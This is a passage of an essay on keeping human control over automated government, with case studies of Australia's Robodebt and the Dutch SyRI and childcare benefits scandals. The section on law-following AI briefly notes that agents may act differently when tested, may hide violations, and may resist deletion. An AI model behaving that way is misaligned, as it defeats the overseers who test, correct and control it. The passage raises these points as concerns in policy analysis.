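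The two views are more compatible than they look. Coglianese and Lehr can be right that the law permits machine decisions even if the systems Citron studied violated people's rights. The agencies could have sent proper notices and kept proper records. Citron's evidence therefore supports allowing automation with conditions at least as well as it supports forbidding it.

An agency might try to avoid the conditions by offering faster decisions to people who give up their right to a hearing. Someone who needs money for this month's rent could hardly refuse. *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021) opposes such bargains, arguing that nobody should induce vulnerable people to sign away basic rights, even if they would be better off by some calculation.

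### Five conditions for keeping control

These works suggest five conditions under which courts and officials could keep control of automated government. The list summarizes what their arguments seem to require, though none of the works gives it in this form.

1. Notice: the agency tells people what it has decided about them and that software was involved. Without notice, people can lose a benefit before they know there is anything to contest.
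2. Reasons: the agency states which facts and rules led to the result. Without reasons, a claimant can say only that the result feels wrong, and a judge cannot tell whether it was lawful.
3. A named official with power to change the result: without one, every employee the claimant reaches can blame the system and nobody can correct it.
4. A court that is obeyed: without one, an agency can lose a case and carry on as before.
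5. The ability to work without the machine: without it, a judge who orders the agency to switch off an unlawful system may also stop everyone's payments.

The last condition has the least basis in administrative law, which developed when agencies were at little risk of losing the ability to do their own work. But Citron's examples show why it belongs on the list. Florida cut its welfare department's staff by 43% after automating benefits, and Texas expected its system to let it cut 60% of its claims assessors within two years.

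An agency can easily meet the third condition on paper but not in practice. In Poland, software recommends how to allocate resources to maximise employment, and clerks are supposed to revise its recommendations. *Political ideology shapes support for the use of AI in policy-making* reports that the clerks question fewer than 1% of them. The recommendations may be good, or the clerks may lack the time or confidence to disagree. Experiments on human reviewers can test the second explanation better than a count of overrides can.

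### Having AI write the procedure

Some writers would change the machine's role as well as the institutions around it. In *A Soft Landing into the Singularity*, Rivelli (2025) proposes "mediated control", in which AI writes procedures but does not run anything itself. He notes that hospitals and airlines use checklists because tired or stressed people make mistakes. Language models are unreliable too, because they usually choose each next word partly at random from several likely ones, so the same question can get different answers. Rivelli therefore finds it paradoxical to replace fallible people with another fallible decision-maker.

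For a housing subsidy, an advanced AI might draft a program for ranking applicants, in separate modules that engineers can test one by one, and explain in writing what each module does and why. The engineers would correct the program and, where possible, prove mathematically that its most important parts do what they should. Elected officials, or voters in a referendum, would then decide whether to adopt it. An ordinary computer would run the finished program, which would treat identical applications identically, while staff watched for behaviour the tests had missed.

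Fixed code would help a court a great deal, since a judge could find out exactly which rule the state had applied. But the systems Citron criticised also ran on rules written into code. Their programmers still got the law wrong, and fixed code makes such errors easier to find only if someone competent reads it.

Rivelli also concedes that a program could become too intricate for people to understand even with its explanations, and that nobody can predict what some simple programs will do without running them. Problems such as managing an economy may not fit fixed rules, which could push governments back towards neural networks. He grants that no framework can guarantee safety against a sufficiently advanced AI that intends to deceive. His proposal suits benefits and licensing better than the economy, because statutes already set out roughly what a benefits or licensing program should do.

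### Building agents that obey the law

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that developers design AI agents to obey human laws. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, explains the appeal of this proposal with two theories of why people obey the law. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes advised anyone who wanted to know the law to view it as would a "bad man" who cares only about penalties. Relying on penalties works badly for AI agents, because it is unclear whether the threat of deletion would deter them, and people might be unable to delete an agent more capable than they are. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought that in a healthy legal system people also treat rules as standards for their own conduct. An agent with that attitude would comply when nobody was watching, and might respect a law's purpose as well as its wording.

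If it worked, this would address Veitch's complaint that punishment does not influence machines. It could also restore part of the check a state loses when it replaces soldiers and clerks who might have refused an unlawful order, because the agent would refuse too.

It is uncertain whether designing AI agents to obey the law would work. Many laws refer to a "reasonable person" or a guilty mind, which are hard to apply to software, though developers could have agents avoid anything that would be illegal if a human did it. Kolt reports that telling an agent to comply with the relevant law sometimes improves its behaviour. Testing is a bigger problem, because agents can often tell when they are being tested and act differently, and a very capable one might hide its violations. Even an agent that always obeyed the law would not protect people from bad laws, and a government that controlled the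 legislature could make its agents enforce whatever it liked.

### Automating the oversight

In *Algorithms and Posthuman Governance*, the sociologist James Hughes (2018) regards replacing human government with algorithms as desirable and inevitable. He thinks human institutions, including public meetings, journalism and demonstrations, are too slow to hold such a government to account. He wants citizens to have their own software for monitoring the state, debating its policies and organising against them. He thinks people will eventually need to connect their brains to machines to keep up.

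Some of the simpler tools already exist. Kenyans have used the app Ushahidi to report election fraud and violence. Helsinki published its council's decisions in a form that let an app alert residents to the ones that concerned them. Hughes also cites a chatbot that had successfully contested 160,000 parking tickets in London and New York by 2016. Such a tool could help with a weakness in Citron's hearings, where many people who would win never appeal.

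Human judges can review automated decisions without working as fast as the software, because one ruling against a rule can invalidate a million decisions that applied it. Automated tools are most useful for finding the errors that ought to come before a judge. These tools also need checking, especially if they come from the company that supplied the government's software.

### A defence of rule by AI

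Sætra (2020), in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, would accept far more delegation than any of these designs. He imagines a society that discovers a "magical decision box". People give the box goals and constraints, and it returns policies. In rigorous tests it has clearly outperformed human experts, with no major errors so far, but nobody can work out how it reasons. Sætra asks whether the society should use it, and builds a case for doing so from three premises:

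1. A society should judge policies by its fundamental moral values, and finding those values is the first purpose of politics.
2. It should implement the policies that are best by that standard.
3. In certain areas, AI is better than humans at finding and enacting them.

He then considers five objections: people need political activity, a government without participation lacks legitimacy, machines cannot be moral, nobody can understand their decisions, and nobody is accountable for those decisions. On participation, he replies that few people help make policy now, and that politics might become easier to join if people had to debate only the values and could leave the rest to the box. He mentions a food-donation service whose participants helped design its algorithm, which made deliveries more efficient and made them seem fairer. On morality, he observes that a machine without morals also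 cannot be corrupted by power, and that people already use AI in decisions about bail.

Danaher's worry about legitimacy started from the same possibility, but Sætra thinks a society can accept such software if people set the fundamental goals and keep mechanisms for control and backup. His defence therefore includes something close to the fifth condition.

The weak point in Sætra's argument is that it separates goals from means. Suppose voters tell an AI system to reduce homelessness at reasonable cost. It could build hostels, subsidise rents or move people out of expensive cities. These policies treat people very differently, and the voters have not chosen between them. Sætra acknowledges that technical questions are also political. Voters could specify which policies they will accept, but the more precisely they do so, the less they delegate to the system.

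The third premise is also hypothetical. Sætra does not claim that AI could run such a system today, and says readers can treat his paper as "null and void" until it can. In a later lecture, summarised by the University of Oslo, he said people who value human involvement in politics might need new and stronger arguments for it.

### Where the comparison with agencies breaks down

Much of administrative law implicitly relies on agencies being made up of people. Judges can question officials about why they acted, and an official who thinks a policy is illegal may leak it. A program doesn't answer a judge's questions or leak policies, so its overseers depend on whatever records its designers chose to keep.

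Courts have weaknesses of their own. They are slow, and by the time a claim reaches a judge, the agency may have updated the software several times, so the version under review is no longer in use. They also mostly see single cases. If a system wrongly rejects 2% of valid claims, one claimant's file won't reveal that. Judges can partly overcome these problems by hearing many claims together and by ordering the agency to hand over old versions and statistics, provided the agency has kept them.

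A deeper problem arises if judges also rely on AI. Kolt reports that some US federal judges have used it to research case law and draft opinions, and that a Brazilian city used it in 2023 to write a law. He warns of a "legal monoculture" in which the same biases appear everywhere, because a handful of companies make the leading models. If an agency's model misreads the phrase "household income" in a statute, a judge who consults an assistant built on the same model may get the same misreading and take it for independent confirmation. The appeal would then do little to correct the error, even though a human had signed every document.

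Kolt calls it "dizzyingly circular" to control AI through laws and institutions that AI has helped to make. AI could also rewrite rules faster than people can learn them, or enforce them so thoroughly that nobody could break an unjust law in protest. These are mostly forecasts, and judges can still check AI's work by hand or decline to use it. Kolt also points out that the law has spent centuries dealing with corporations and governments, which are more powerful than any person, though he calls its record "mixed".

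### Duties before the system starts work

Santoro (2026) argues that review after a decision is made comes too late. When a case reaches a judge, the agency has already chosen the system's goal, signed the contract and perhaps dismissed the staff who previously did the work. The judge can annul one decision, but reversing the choices that produced it is much harder. *Potential negative effects of artificial intelligence in Kazakhstan's public sector* reviews scholarship that similarly attributes the most serious harms more to the institutional settings in which governments authorise and deploy these systems than to isolated technical failures.

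This is a good objection to relying on appeals alone, but a legislature can impose duties much earlier. Before an agency buys a system, the law could require it to publish the rules the software will apply and invite comments on them. The contract could require the supplier to record the basis of every decision and give courts access to the program. The law could also require the agency to test the software on old cases officials had decided by hand, and to keep enough trained staff to resume the work. A judge could then stop a purchase that broke these requirements before anyone lost a benefit.

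Two obstacles remain. Courts often hear cases only from people who have been harmed or are about to be, and it may be impossible to identify those people before a system starts operating. The legislature might therefore have to let an auditor or a claimants' association sue on their behalf. The agency also needs staff who can tell whether the supplier has delivered what the contract promised, and an agency that automates because it has lost its experts will struggle to find them.

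## Australia's Robodebt scheme

From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government told hundreds of thousands of people to repay welfare benefits, based on a calculation that could not establish whether they owed anything. Journalists called the scheme Robodebt. Its software was far simpler than agentic AI and did little more than compare two records and divide one number by another. But the scheme is a good test of the two arguments, because Australia already had most of the controls that defenders of automated government recommend: government lawyers, an ombudsman who investigates agencies, a tribunal for appeals and independent courts. A royal commission, the country's most powerful form of public inquiry, later examined why these controls took so long to work.

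### How averaging created debts

In Australia, a person's benefit depends on what she earns each fortnight. Recipients reported their earnings to the Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits. Employers reported each worker's pay to the tax office as a single sum for a longer period, often the whole financial year. Robodebt compared the two records. If they differed and the recipient did not explain why, the software spread the employer's figure evenly over the period. For a full year, each fortnight got one twenty-sixth of the total, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026). If the person had received more in benefits than this average allowed, the department demanded the excess back.

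Here is an invented example with simplified benefit rules. A woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the other 13 on benefit, earning nothing. She reports all this correctly. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200 a fortnight.

1. Her employer reports 13 × A$2,000 = A$26,000 for the year.
2. The software divides this by 26 and assigns her A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those in which she earned nothing.
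3. With earnings of A$1,000, each benefit payment should have been 0.5 × (A$1,000 − A$200) = A$400 lower.
4. The department claims back A$400 for each of the 13 benefit fortnights, or A$5,200.

She owes nothing. The scheme also added a 10% penalty to debts, which would bring the demand to A$5,720.

If the employer had given the exact dates of her job, the software would have assigned A$2,000 to each fortnight she worked and nothing to the others, and it would have found no debt. But employers only had to report which financial year the earnings were for. Exact dates would not have helped a casual worker whose hours changed from week to week, because averaging would still have assigned earnings to fortnights when she had none.

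Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher at the Australian National University, analysed government data for the Royal Commission. He found that almost no benefit recipients with earnings had a completely stable income while the scheme ran, and that many people received benefits for only part of a year, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*. Whiteford writes in Austaxpolicy that averaging works particularly badly for students because the academic and tax years do not coincide.

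The method also conflicted with the law. The Social Security Act bases benefits on actual fortnightly income so that people get help in the weeks when they earn little. To recover an overpayment, the department had to be satisfied that the person had been overpaid in a particular fortnight. An annual income figure cannot establish that, as a lawyer explained to the legal magazine LSJ.

### Removing the officer's check

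The department had compared tax and benefit records for years before Robodebt. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), a blog post that reproduces the overview of the Royal Commission's final report, describes the old procedure. Each year the department picked about 20,000 files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer read each file and contacted the recipient. If that did not resolve the discrepancy, the officer made the employer supply more precise payment records. Officers averaged income only in limited circumstances, often after the recipient had agreed that the average matched their actual earnings.

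Under Robodebt, the tax office's figure was enough to create a debt unless the recipient disproved it. The government wanted to examine 866,857 possible overpayments from three past financial years, which would have taken officers about 43 years at their old pace. It expected a package of measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Most of the savings were to come from Robodebt, and they depended on keeping staff out of the process. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 letters a week, equal to the number of files officers used to review in a year.

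The scheme almost immediately failed to meet the first three of the five conditions for keeping control of automated government: notice, reasons and a named official who can change the result.

Letters often failed to reach people because the department sent them to the addresses in its records, which were often years out of date. In the 2015 pilots only about 40% of people contacted the department, so it could have expected to average most recipients' incomes by default. Some people first learned of a debt from a debt collector. The letters that did arrive asked people to confirm their employer's name and their earnings online, without warning them what would follow. The woman in the example would have seen A$26,000, which was correct for the year, and triggered the false debt by confirming it.

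The debt notices did not explain the calculation, so she would have had no way to find the mistake. She also could not easily have reached an official who could correct it. The department left its compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online, and it told its officers to send callers back to the website. To clear herself, she would have needed payslips from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had advised people to keep them for six months.

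By 27 January 2017 the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76% of those the online system had dealt with. Newspapers had by then published many examples of demonstrably wrong debts, and they reported the suicide of a young man who had received one. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) states that several people took their own lives while the government pursued them for false debts.

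### Warnings inside the government

Officials knew about the legal problem before the scheme began. In late 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, the ministry responsible for benefit law, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. In February 2015 officials from the Department of Human Services told Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services, that the plan would need a change in the law, and he agreed that the two departments should work on one. Parliament would have had to retrospectively change the basis on which people had received benefits years before, and the Royal Commission thought this would certainly have met opposition.

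The proposal that went to Cabinet the next month avoided the difficulty by not mentioning averaging. It claimed that the measure needed no legislation and would not change how the department assessed income. A Cabinet committee approved it on 25 March 2015. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled officials at Social Services while the departments were preparing the proposal.

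The Commonwealth Ombudsman had the next chance to stop the scheme when he began investigating it in early 2017, after the press reports. Social Services gave him a new opinion by one of its own lawyers, which said the department could use averaged income "as a last resort" but cited no statute or case. When he asked for earlier advice, officials gave him the 2014 opinion and said Human Services had since changed the scheme to let people correct the tax office's figures. This was false, because the original plan had also allowed corrections. The Ombudsman reported in April 2017 that the scheme followed the law, and ministers then cited his report against anyone who said it did not.

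In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It classed her conduct and Withnell's as serious corruption and cleared the four other people the Royal Commission had referred to it, including Morrison. It referred neither Withnell nor Wilson to prosecutors, because a criminal court could not admit key statements from the investigation as evidence.

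### Tribunal rulings without effect

People who received a debt notice could challenge it at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed agencies' decisions more cheaply and informally than a court. From 2016 its members began to reject debts calculated from averaged income. On 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, gave the first of five rulings that explained why the scheme was unlawful, according to the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, a transcript from after the change of government. His main point was that an average does not prove what someone earned in a given fortnight, so it cannot prove a debt.

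The department should have either appealed to a higher tier of the tribunal or accepted the rulings and changed its method. Instead, it recalculated the debts of the people who had won and went on averaging everyone else's income. The law required the government to apply its policy with due regard to relevant tribunal decisions. But the tribunal did not publish its first-tier rulings, so few outsiders could see that the department was ignoring them.

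The Royal Commission counted 431 cases in which the tribunal was not satisfied with debts based on averaging, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. The figure in the transcript is 424. The tribunal accepted averaging in another 114 cases, but the Royal Commission found that those decisions had not considered the relevant statutory provisions. On the newspaper's figures, the tribunal was not satisfied with the debts in 79% of the 545 cases.

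The rulings had so little effect partly because nobody with authority had to read them. The manager of the department's appeals branch told the Royal Commission that she had not read a key tribunal decision or the 2014 legal advice. The New Daily reports that she said a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made in a year. That is about 33 decisions per employee, and most presumably had nothing to do with averaging. The staff had other work, but a few could have sorted the decisions and sent the important ones to their superiors.

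The department exploited the weakness Citron had seen in individual hearings. Each tribunal ruling settled only one case, so the department could lose hundreds of cases with little effect on the scheme as long as most people paid without appealing. Appealing was also hard because a claimant first had to work out from the department's documents what the software had done.

### How the Federal Court ended the scheme

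In August 2018, more than a year after Carney's first ruling, the law firm Clayton Utz sent Social Services a draft opinion that the law did not permit averaging. The department never asked the firm to finish it.

The Federal Court was harder to ignore because a ruling there would have settled whether the method itself was lawful. In early 2019 Legal Aid Victoria brought a case for a woman named Masterton. The government's own lawyers advised in March that averaging could not establish her debt. Rather than defend its method in court, the department recalculated her debt to zero, hoping the case would end without a judgment. But it also agreed to consult the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, who concluded in September that averaged tax data could not by itself prove anyone owed a debt.

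The government then gave way in a second case, *Amato*. On 19 November 2019 the minister for government services announced that the department would no longer raise debts solely from averaged income. The settlement of *Amato* soon afterwards included a declaration by the court that a decision-maker could not be satisfied from such data that a debt existed. By then, 32 months had passed since Carney's first ruling and nearly five years since the early pilots began. The fourth condition, a court that is obeyed, was therefore met at the Federal Court but not at the tribunal.

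Victims also brought a class action. In May 2020 the Solicitor-General advised that the government was bound to lose on their claim for unjust enrichment, a legal ground for recovering money that someone has no right to keep. The government then promised to refund the debts people had paid and cancel the rest. The Royal Commission put the refunds at A$746 million, for some 381,000 people, and the total written off at A$1.751 billion. The second figure probably includes debts that people had already paid, because *Accountability and justice*, a report that called for a royal commission, estimates that the government had raised about A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against roughly 433,000 people, an average of about A$4,000 each.

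The class action settled in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to start. The Federal Court approved the A$1.872 billion settlement in June 2021. Most of it was refunds and cancelled debts, which only returned people to where they would have been without the scheme. Later inquiries uncovered more misconduct, and the victims' lawyers appealed for more compensation. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

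Officials faced milder consequences. An investigation by the Australian Public Service Commission ended in 2024 with several fines and demotions but no dismissals.

### What the case says about human control

People kept control of the software throughout Robodebt. Officials chose the method, senior people had received written warnings that it was probably unlawful, and a minister ended it with an announcement. Anyone could have reproduced a debt with a calculator and the tax office's figures, and a dishonest department could have averaged incomes by hand. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over conflicting evidence, does little to explain the conduct of officials who hid the evidence.

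But it could not have done so to nearly as many people. Under the old procedure, hundreds of thousands of false debts would have required a large staff of officers to approve calculations that many of them could see were wrong. Some employees did object. One, Colleen Taylor, tried to raise the problem with her superiors in 2017. Before automation, an officer with her doubts could at least have asked the employer for better records before creating a debt. The software created debts without any officer, so she could not stop them this way. This supports the claim by Kulveit and colleagues that a state becomes harder to restrain when it no longer needs many people to carry out its orders.

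Both sides can cite the long delay. Critics can point out that a system based on simple division stayed in use despite nearly three years of adverse rulings. A tribunal member could find its error by reading the statute, which would not be enough to find one in a complex statistical model. Defenders can reply that the delay came mainly from concealed legal advice and unpublished rulings, which had little to do with the software's complexity. A legislature can require agencies to disclose such advice and publish such rulings.

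I find the defenders' reply convincing as an account of Robodebt, but it also shows how much their argument assumes. Catherine Holmes, the former judge who led the Royal Commission, wrote that four oversight bodies, including the Ombudsman and the tribunal, had done nothing to hinder the scheme, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's banking regulator, APRA. Controls that exist in law can fail for years if officials mislead the people who operate them.

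The department met the fifth condition, the ability to work without the machine, but Robodebt barely tested it. Stopping the averaging did not interrupt anyone's benefits, because the software recovered old debts and did not make the regular payments. The department had also kept or regained enough staff. The online system worked so badly that the department had to hire many temporary workers to handle enquiries. By September 2019 the scheme had cost A$606 million and recovered A$785 million, before the government refunded most of the money.

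### Australian law on automated decisions since 2023

The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) makes 57 recommendations, many of which concern ordinary administration. For example, it recommends that budget proposals include any legal advice on whether they need legislation, that agencies have a duty to help the Ombudsman, and that the tribunal's successor publish first-tier rulings that reach significant conclusions of law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reported in 2026 that the government had carried out the recommendations on budget proposals and dealing with the Ombudsman.

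Two recommendations deal directly with automation. The first is that the government should consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. Under this recommendation, people should have a clear way to seek review, agencies should say on their websites that they use automation and explain in plain language how it works, and independent experts should be able to examine the rules and algorithms. The second is for a body with power to monitor and audit the systems, which could carry out the kind of system-wide quality control that Citron proposed.

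Progress on these two has been slow. In November 2023 the government accepted the recommendations, some of them only in principle. It agreed to consider a legal framework, as Brookes reports in *Govt urged to act on automated decision-making reform*. The Attorney-General's Department consulted the public from November 2024 to January 2025 and published a summary of the responses in August 2025 (*Automated Decision-Making Reform*, 2025). According to Pollock's *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* (2026), it was announced in July 2026 that the Attorney-General would lead development of a framework for federal agencies, as one of the government's AI safety priorities.

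The Office of Parliamentary Counsel already tells departments, in its *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026), that a system needs express authority from Parliament to make administrative decisions under legislation. It also expects such laws to contain safeguards and to identify who is responsible for the system, usually a minister or the head of the agency. This would make it harder to introduce another Robodebt without a vote. But it only partly meets the third condition, because a claimant with a wrong debt needs to reach someone who will look at her file, and a minister is unlikely to do that. Drafting guidance also cannot stop an agency that hides from Cabinet that a plan needs legislation.

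There may also be a gap in the courts' powers. AUSPUBLAW's *The Rise of Automated Decision-Making in the Administrative State* (2021) argues that a fully automated result may not count as a "decision" under Australia's main statute on judicial review, because a majority of judges in an earlier case understood a decision to involve a mental process. An agency could then avoid review under that statute by removing the last human from the process. The gap did not protect Robodebt, since *Masterton* and *Amato* both reached the Federal Court. A new law could still close it by stating that automated results are decisions.

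From 10 December 2026, privacy policies will have to include key details about the use of automated decisions, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Automated Decision Making* (2025). This is a weak form of notice because the policy may tell readers only that an agency uses software for some decisions, while the woman in the example needed to know that the agency had averaged her income.

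Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill on 7 September 2026 that would go further. It would require agencies to tell people when they had used automation to decide an outcome, let humans override the result, and strengthen oversight of the systems, according to her *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026). In *Safeguards are urgently needed to prevent a Robodebt repeat* (2026), Chaney claims that new tools in aged care and disability support already leave staff little room to override the software. This needs independent confirmation because she is campaigning for the bill. The government was unlikely to support the bill because it was still consulting on its own safeguards. As of September 2026, more than three years after the Royal Commission reported, Australia had no general law on how its agencies may automate decisions.

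## The Netherlands: a fraud system stopped by a court and a benefits scandal that courts let pass

Australia's Robodebt scheme continued for years because officials ignored a tribunal that had found its error. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority seldom had adverse rulings to ignore, because the country's highest administrative court accepted its harshest practice until October 2019. Less than four months later, a lower court struck down the legal basis of SyRI, a system that linked government databases to find people to investigate for fraud. Dutch judges could apply the same constitution and human rights treaties in both cases, but they protected people only in the SyRI case.

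### How SyRI selected people

Dutch agencies had linked their records long before SyRI. In a project called Waterproof, which began in 2005, officials used water companies' figures to check the living situation of welfare recipients in 65 municipalities. Someone who claims to live alone but uses enough water for a family may have an undeclared partner. In 2014 SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, or "risk indication system") gained a basis in statute. The judgment that ended it, The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), describes how a project worked:

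1. Two or more public bodies, such as a city council and the tax authority, asked the minister of social affairs to run a project.
2. They supplied their records. The law allowed 17 categories of data, including work, taxes, housing, property and past fines.
3. A data agency replaced names with codes, linked the records and scored them with a risk model. Each warning sign earned points, and rarer signs earned more. A total above a preset cut-off made a potential hit.
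4. Analysts at the labour inspectorate examined the potential hits with the names restored, discarded those they thought mistaken, and sent a "risk report" on each of the others to the bodies taking part.

A risk report meant that a person was worth investigating. It did not stop anyone's benefit, and an agency could not punish someone based on it alone. But the ministry could keep the report for up to two years and pass it to the police on request, and nobody had to tell the person about it.

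The state ran only five projects after the law took effect, and it used SyRI only in what it regarded as problem districts, including parts of Rotterdam and Haarlem.

### Why the court struck SyRI down

In March 2018 a coalition sued the state. The coalition included the Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists, two civil rights groups, an association of psychotherapists and two well-known writers. The trade union confederation FNV joined the lawsuit, and the United Nations' special rapporteur on extreme poverty supported it.

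The court refused to hear the two writers' claims because they could not show that SyRI had processed their data. Few could have shown this, since the state did not tell people that it had used their records. The case went ahead only because Dutch law lets interest groups sue on behalf of the people they represent.

The groups relied mainly on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. A government may interfere with private life only if the law allows it and the interference is "necessary in a democratic society" for a purpose such as the country's economic wellbeing. The Dutch constitution requires judges to apply such treaty provisions even when a statute conflicts with them.

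The judges accepted the state's argument that fighting fraud was a pressing social need, which mildly disappointed a commentator at OpenGlobalRights. They also thought the government should use new technology to fight fraud. But they held that the law did not strike a fair balance between this aim and people's privacy, largely because of its secrecy.

The state had refused to disclose the risk model or its warning signs, arguing that people would change their behaviour to avoid detection. It told the court that SyRI merely compared existing facts using a simple decision tree. The claimants said it used self-learning software. The judges could not tell who was right. They assumed in the state's favour that it was not using such software yet, but noted that the law allowed it to.

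Secrecy also made it hard to contest a risk report or find out whether the model discriminated. The judges took the risk of discrimination seriously because the model used so much personal data and could have linked fraud to poverty or an immigrant background. Analysts checked the results for mistakes, but this did not reassure the judges because outsiders could not find out how the final selection was made. No independent body examined beforehand whether a project needed all the data it collected.

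The judges said that the law needed either some insight into the model or other safeguards to make up for the lack of it, so the ruling did not forbid secret models altogether. An independent auditor with full access might have saved SyRI. The court also declined to order the state to publish its models. It left open whether a risk report counted as an automated decision, which matters for laws that require a human to decide. The government did not appeal.

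### How a small error became a large debt

The childcare allowance, which dates from 2005, pays part of the cost of childcare, and parents pay the rest. The tax authority's benefits department paid it in advance and at first checked claims only after payment, sometimes five years later. Under its "all or nothing" approach, if a parent could not prove that she had paid her full share, the department set her allowance for the year to zero and demanded all of it back.

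Suppose a year of childcare costs €15,000 and the allowance covers 80% of it, or €12,000. The parent owes the other €3,000 but can prove that she paid only €2,700. On a proportional calculation, the department would accept costs of €14,700 and an allowance of €11,760, so she would repay €240. Under "all or nothing" she had to repay the full €12,000, which is 50 times as much. In a more extreme real case, a court ruled in 2015 that parents had to repay €27,554 because €77.32 was outstanding, according to NL Times.

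The department also decided whether a parent had acted with malice or gross negligence. If it decided she had, it refused her a personal payment plan and demanded the money in 24 equal instalments, which came to €500 a month in the example. Parents who could not pay risked losing their cars or homes.

### What the model did and what people did

The department used an algorithm that discriminated, and popular accounts often blame it for the whole scandal. According to the Childcare Allowance Parliamentary Inquiry Committee's *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the model learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications and used several dozen indicators to pick out suspicious ones. One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that using this indicator had been discriminatory from at least March 2016 to October 2018.

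But the model only selected which applications officials would check by hand. For example, a department might receive 10,000 applications from Dutch applicants and 10,000 from foreign applicants, with a small error in 10% of each group's applications. If it checks 2% of the Dutch applications and 10% of the foreign ones, it will find about 20 errors in the Dutch group and 100 in the foreign group, although both groups made equally many. The "all or nothing" approach then turned each error found into a crushing debt. Under a proportional rule, the selection would still have been discriminatory, but most of the families would have faced small bills.

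Many families came under suspicion without any use of the model. In 2013 the press revealed that a Bulgarian gang had used fake addresses to collect Dutch benefits. The tax authority set up a team to pursue the organisers of such frauds. When officials suspected a childcare business, they stopped its customers' allowances as a group, sometimes without warning and before investigating any of them individually. The National Ombudsman criticised one such operation, against 232 families, in 2017. The department also had a financial motive, because it received €25 million for extra checks and had to recoup that sum every year by cutting wrongly awarded benefits.

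The law also lacked a safeguard that officials could have used to spare such families. In 2004 the Council of State, which advises the government on bills, recommended a hardship clause that would let the department depart from the rules in extreme cases. The cabinet refused, arguing, in the committee's paraphrase, that the department had to operate like a machine because it handled so many benefits. Parliament passed the law without the clause, so the department had little room for exceptions even before the risk model existed.

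The statute was harsh, but it did not require the department to reclaim everything. The committee concluded that the judges had been stricter than the law required. The judges eventually adopted a proportional approach, which they could have done years earlier.

The committee's work doesn't show how many families the model selected, because parliament left risk profiles out of the committee's remit. The total number of victims is also uncertain. About 69,000 people applied for compensation, and the government has recognised more than 43,000 of them as victims, according to the government announcement *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (Rijksoverheid, 2026). NL Times (2026) reported in June that sources claimed 20,000 parents had wrongly received compensation. If they are right, the true number of victims could be little more than half the official one.

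### Eight years of rulings against parents

The Council of State (Raad van State) advises on bills and also contains the highest administrative court for benefits disputes of this kind. That court accepted the "all or nothing" approach from 2011 until 23 October 2019, when two of its rulings replaced that approach with a proportional one. Its review, *Lessen uit de kinderopvangtoeslagzaken* (2021), defends full repayment where parents could not account for any of the money, but not where they could account for part of it. The judges had wanted to interpret the law uniformly so that it would be equal and predictable for everyone. They admitted that this kept them from reaching fair results in cases with minor errors.

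The lower courts mostly followed the strict line. NL Times reports that a group of judges later reviewed 16,753 childcare allowance cases from 2010 to 2019 and found that parents had won 23.2% of them. The higher court usually ruled against the parents on appeal. *Mens of computer* (Bolhuis, 2021) says that most judges saw little room for leniency even when they thought the outcome disproportionate. A small minority, mainly in Rotterdam and The Hague, departed from the strict line.

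Judges may also have lacked part of the evidence. A speaker alleged in a 2021 lecture, published by the Dutch national archive (Nationaal Archief), that the tax authority withheld records that helped parents, such as notes of phone calls in which they had asked what was missing. The speaker also said that some district courts had complained to the Council of State about this. The parliamentary committee did not examine individual judgments, but it found that officials had supplied incomplete information to achieve particular legal or political outcomes, including when compiling files for court cases.

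The court could have noticed more by itself. Aleid Wolfsen, who chaired the data protection authority, said the court's judges had apparently never realised that the cases largely concerned people with dual nationality, according to Dutch News' *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal* (2021). He thought the number of people involved made this inexcusable. A judge would not see such a pattern in a single appeal about a missing payment, but a court that hears these appeals for eight years has a much better chance.

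At least one official recognised the injustice early. In March 2017, after a Council of State ruling, Sandra Palmen, a legal specialist in the benefits department, wrote that the department had stopped about 300 people's allowances on the wrong legal ground and without proper reasons. She advised her superiors to compensate them. The government did not decide to do so until late 2019.

### Why judges stopped one system and not the other

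The groups that sued over SyRI challenged the law behind it, so the judges in The Hague had to examine the system as a whole. The parents, by contrast, each challenged a debt. A judge in a benefits case had a file with a missing payment and a statute that seemed to settle the matter. The risk model hardly came up, because the file didn't show why the department had selected that parent. Citron's criticism of individual hearings applies here too, because judges can decide thousands of cases without anyone examining the system that produced them.

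The courts also treated missing information in opposite ways. The state lost the SyRI case partly because it would not show the judges how its model worked. In the benefits cases, parents had to prove their payments and lost the whole benefit if they could not. The Council of State's judges have since concluded that they should check an agency's information more critically and actively look for the facts when the two sides are so unequal.

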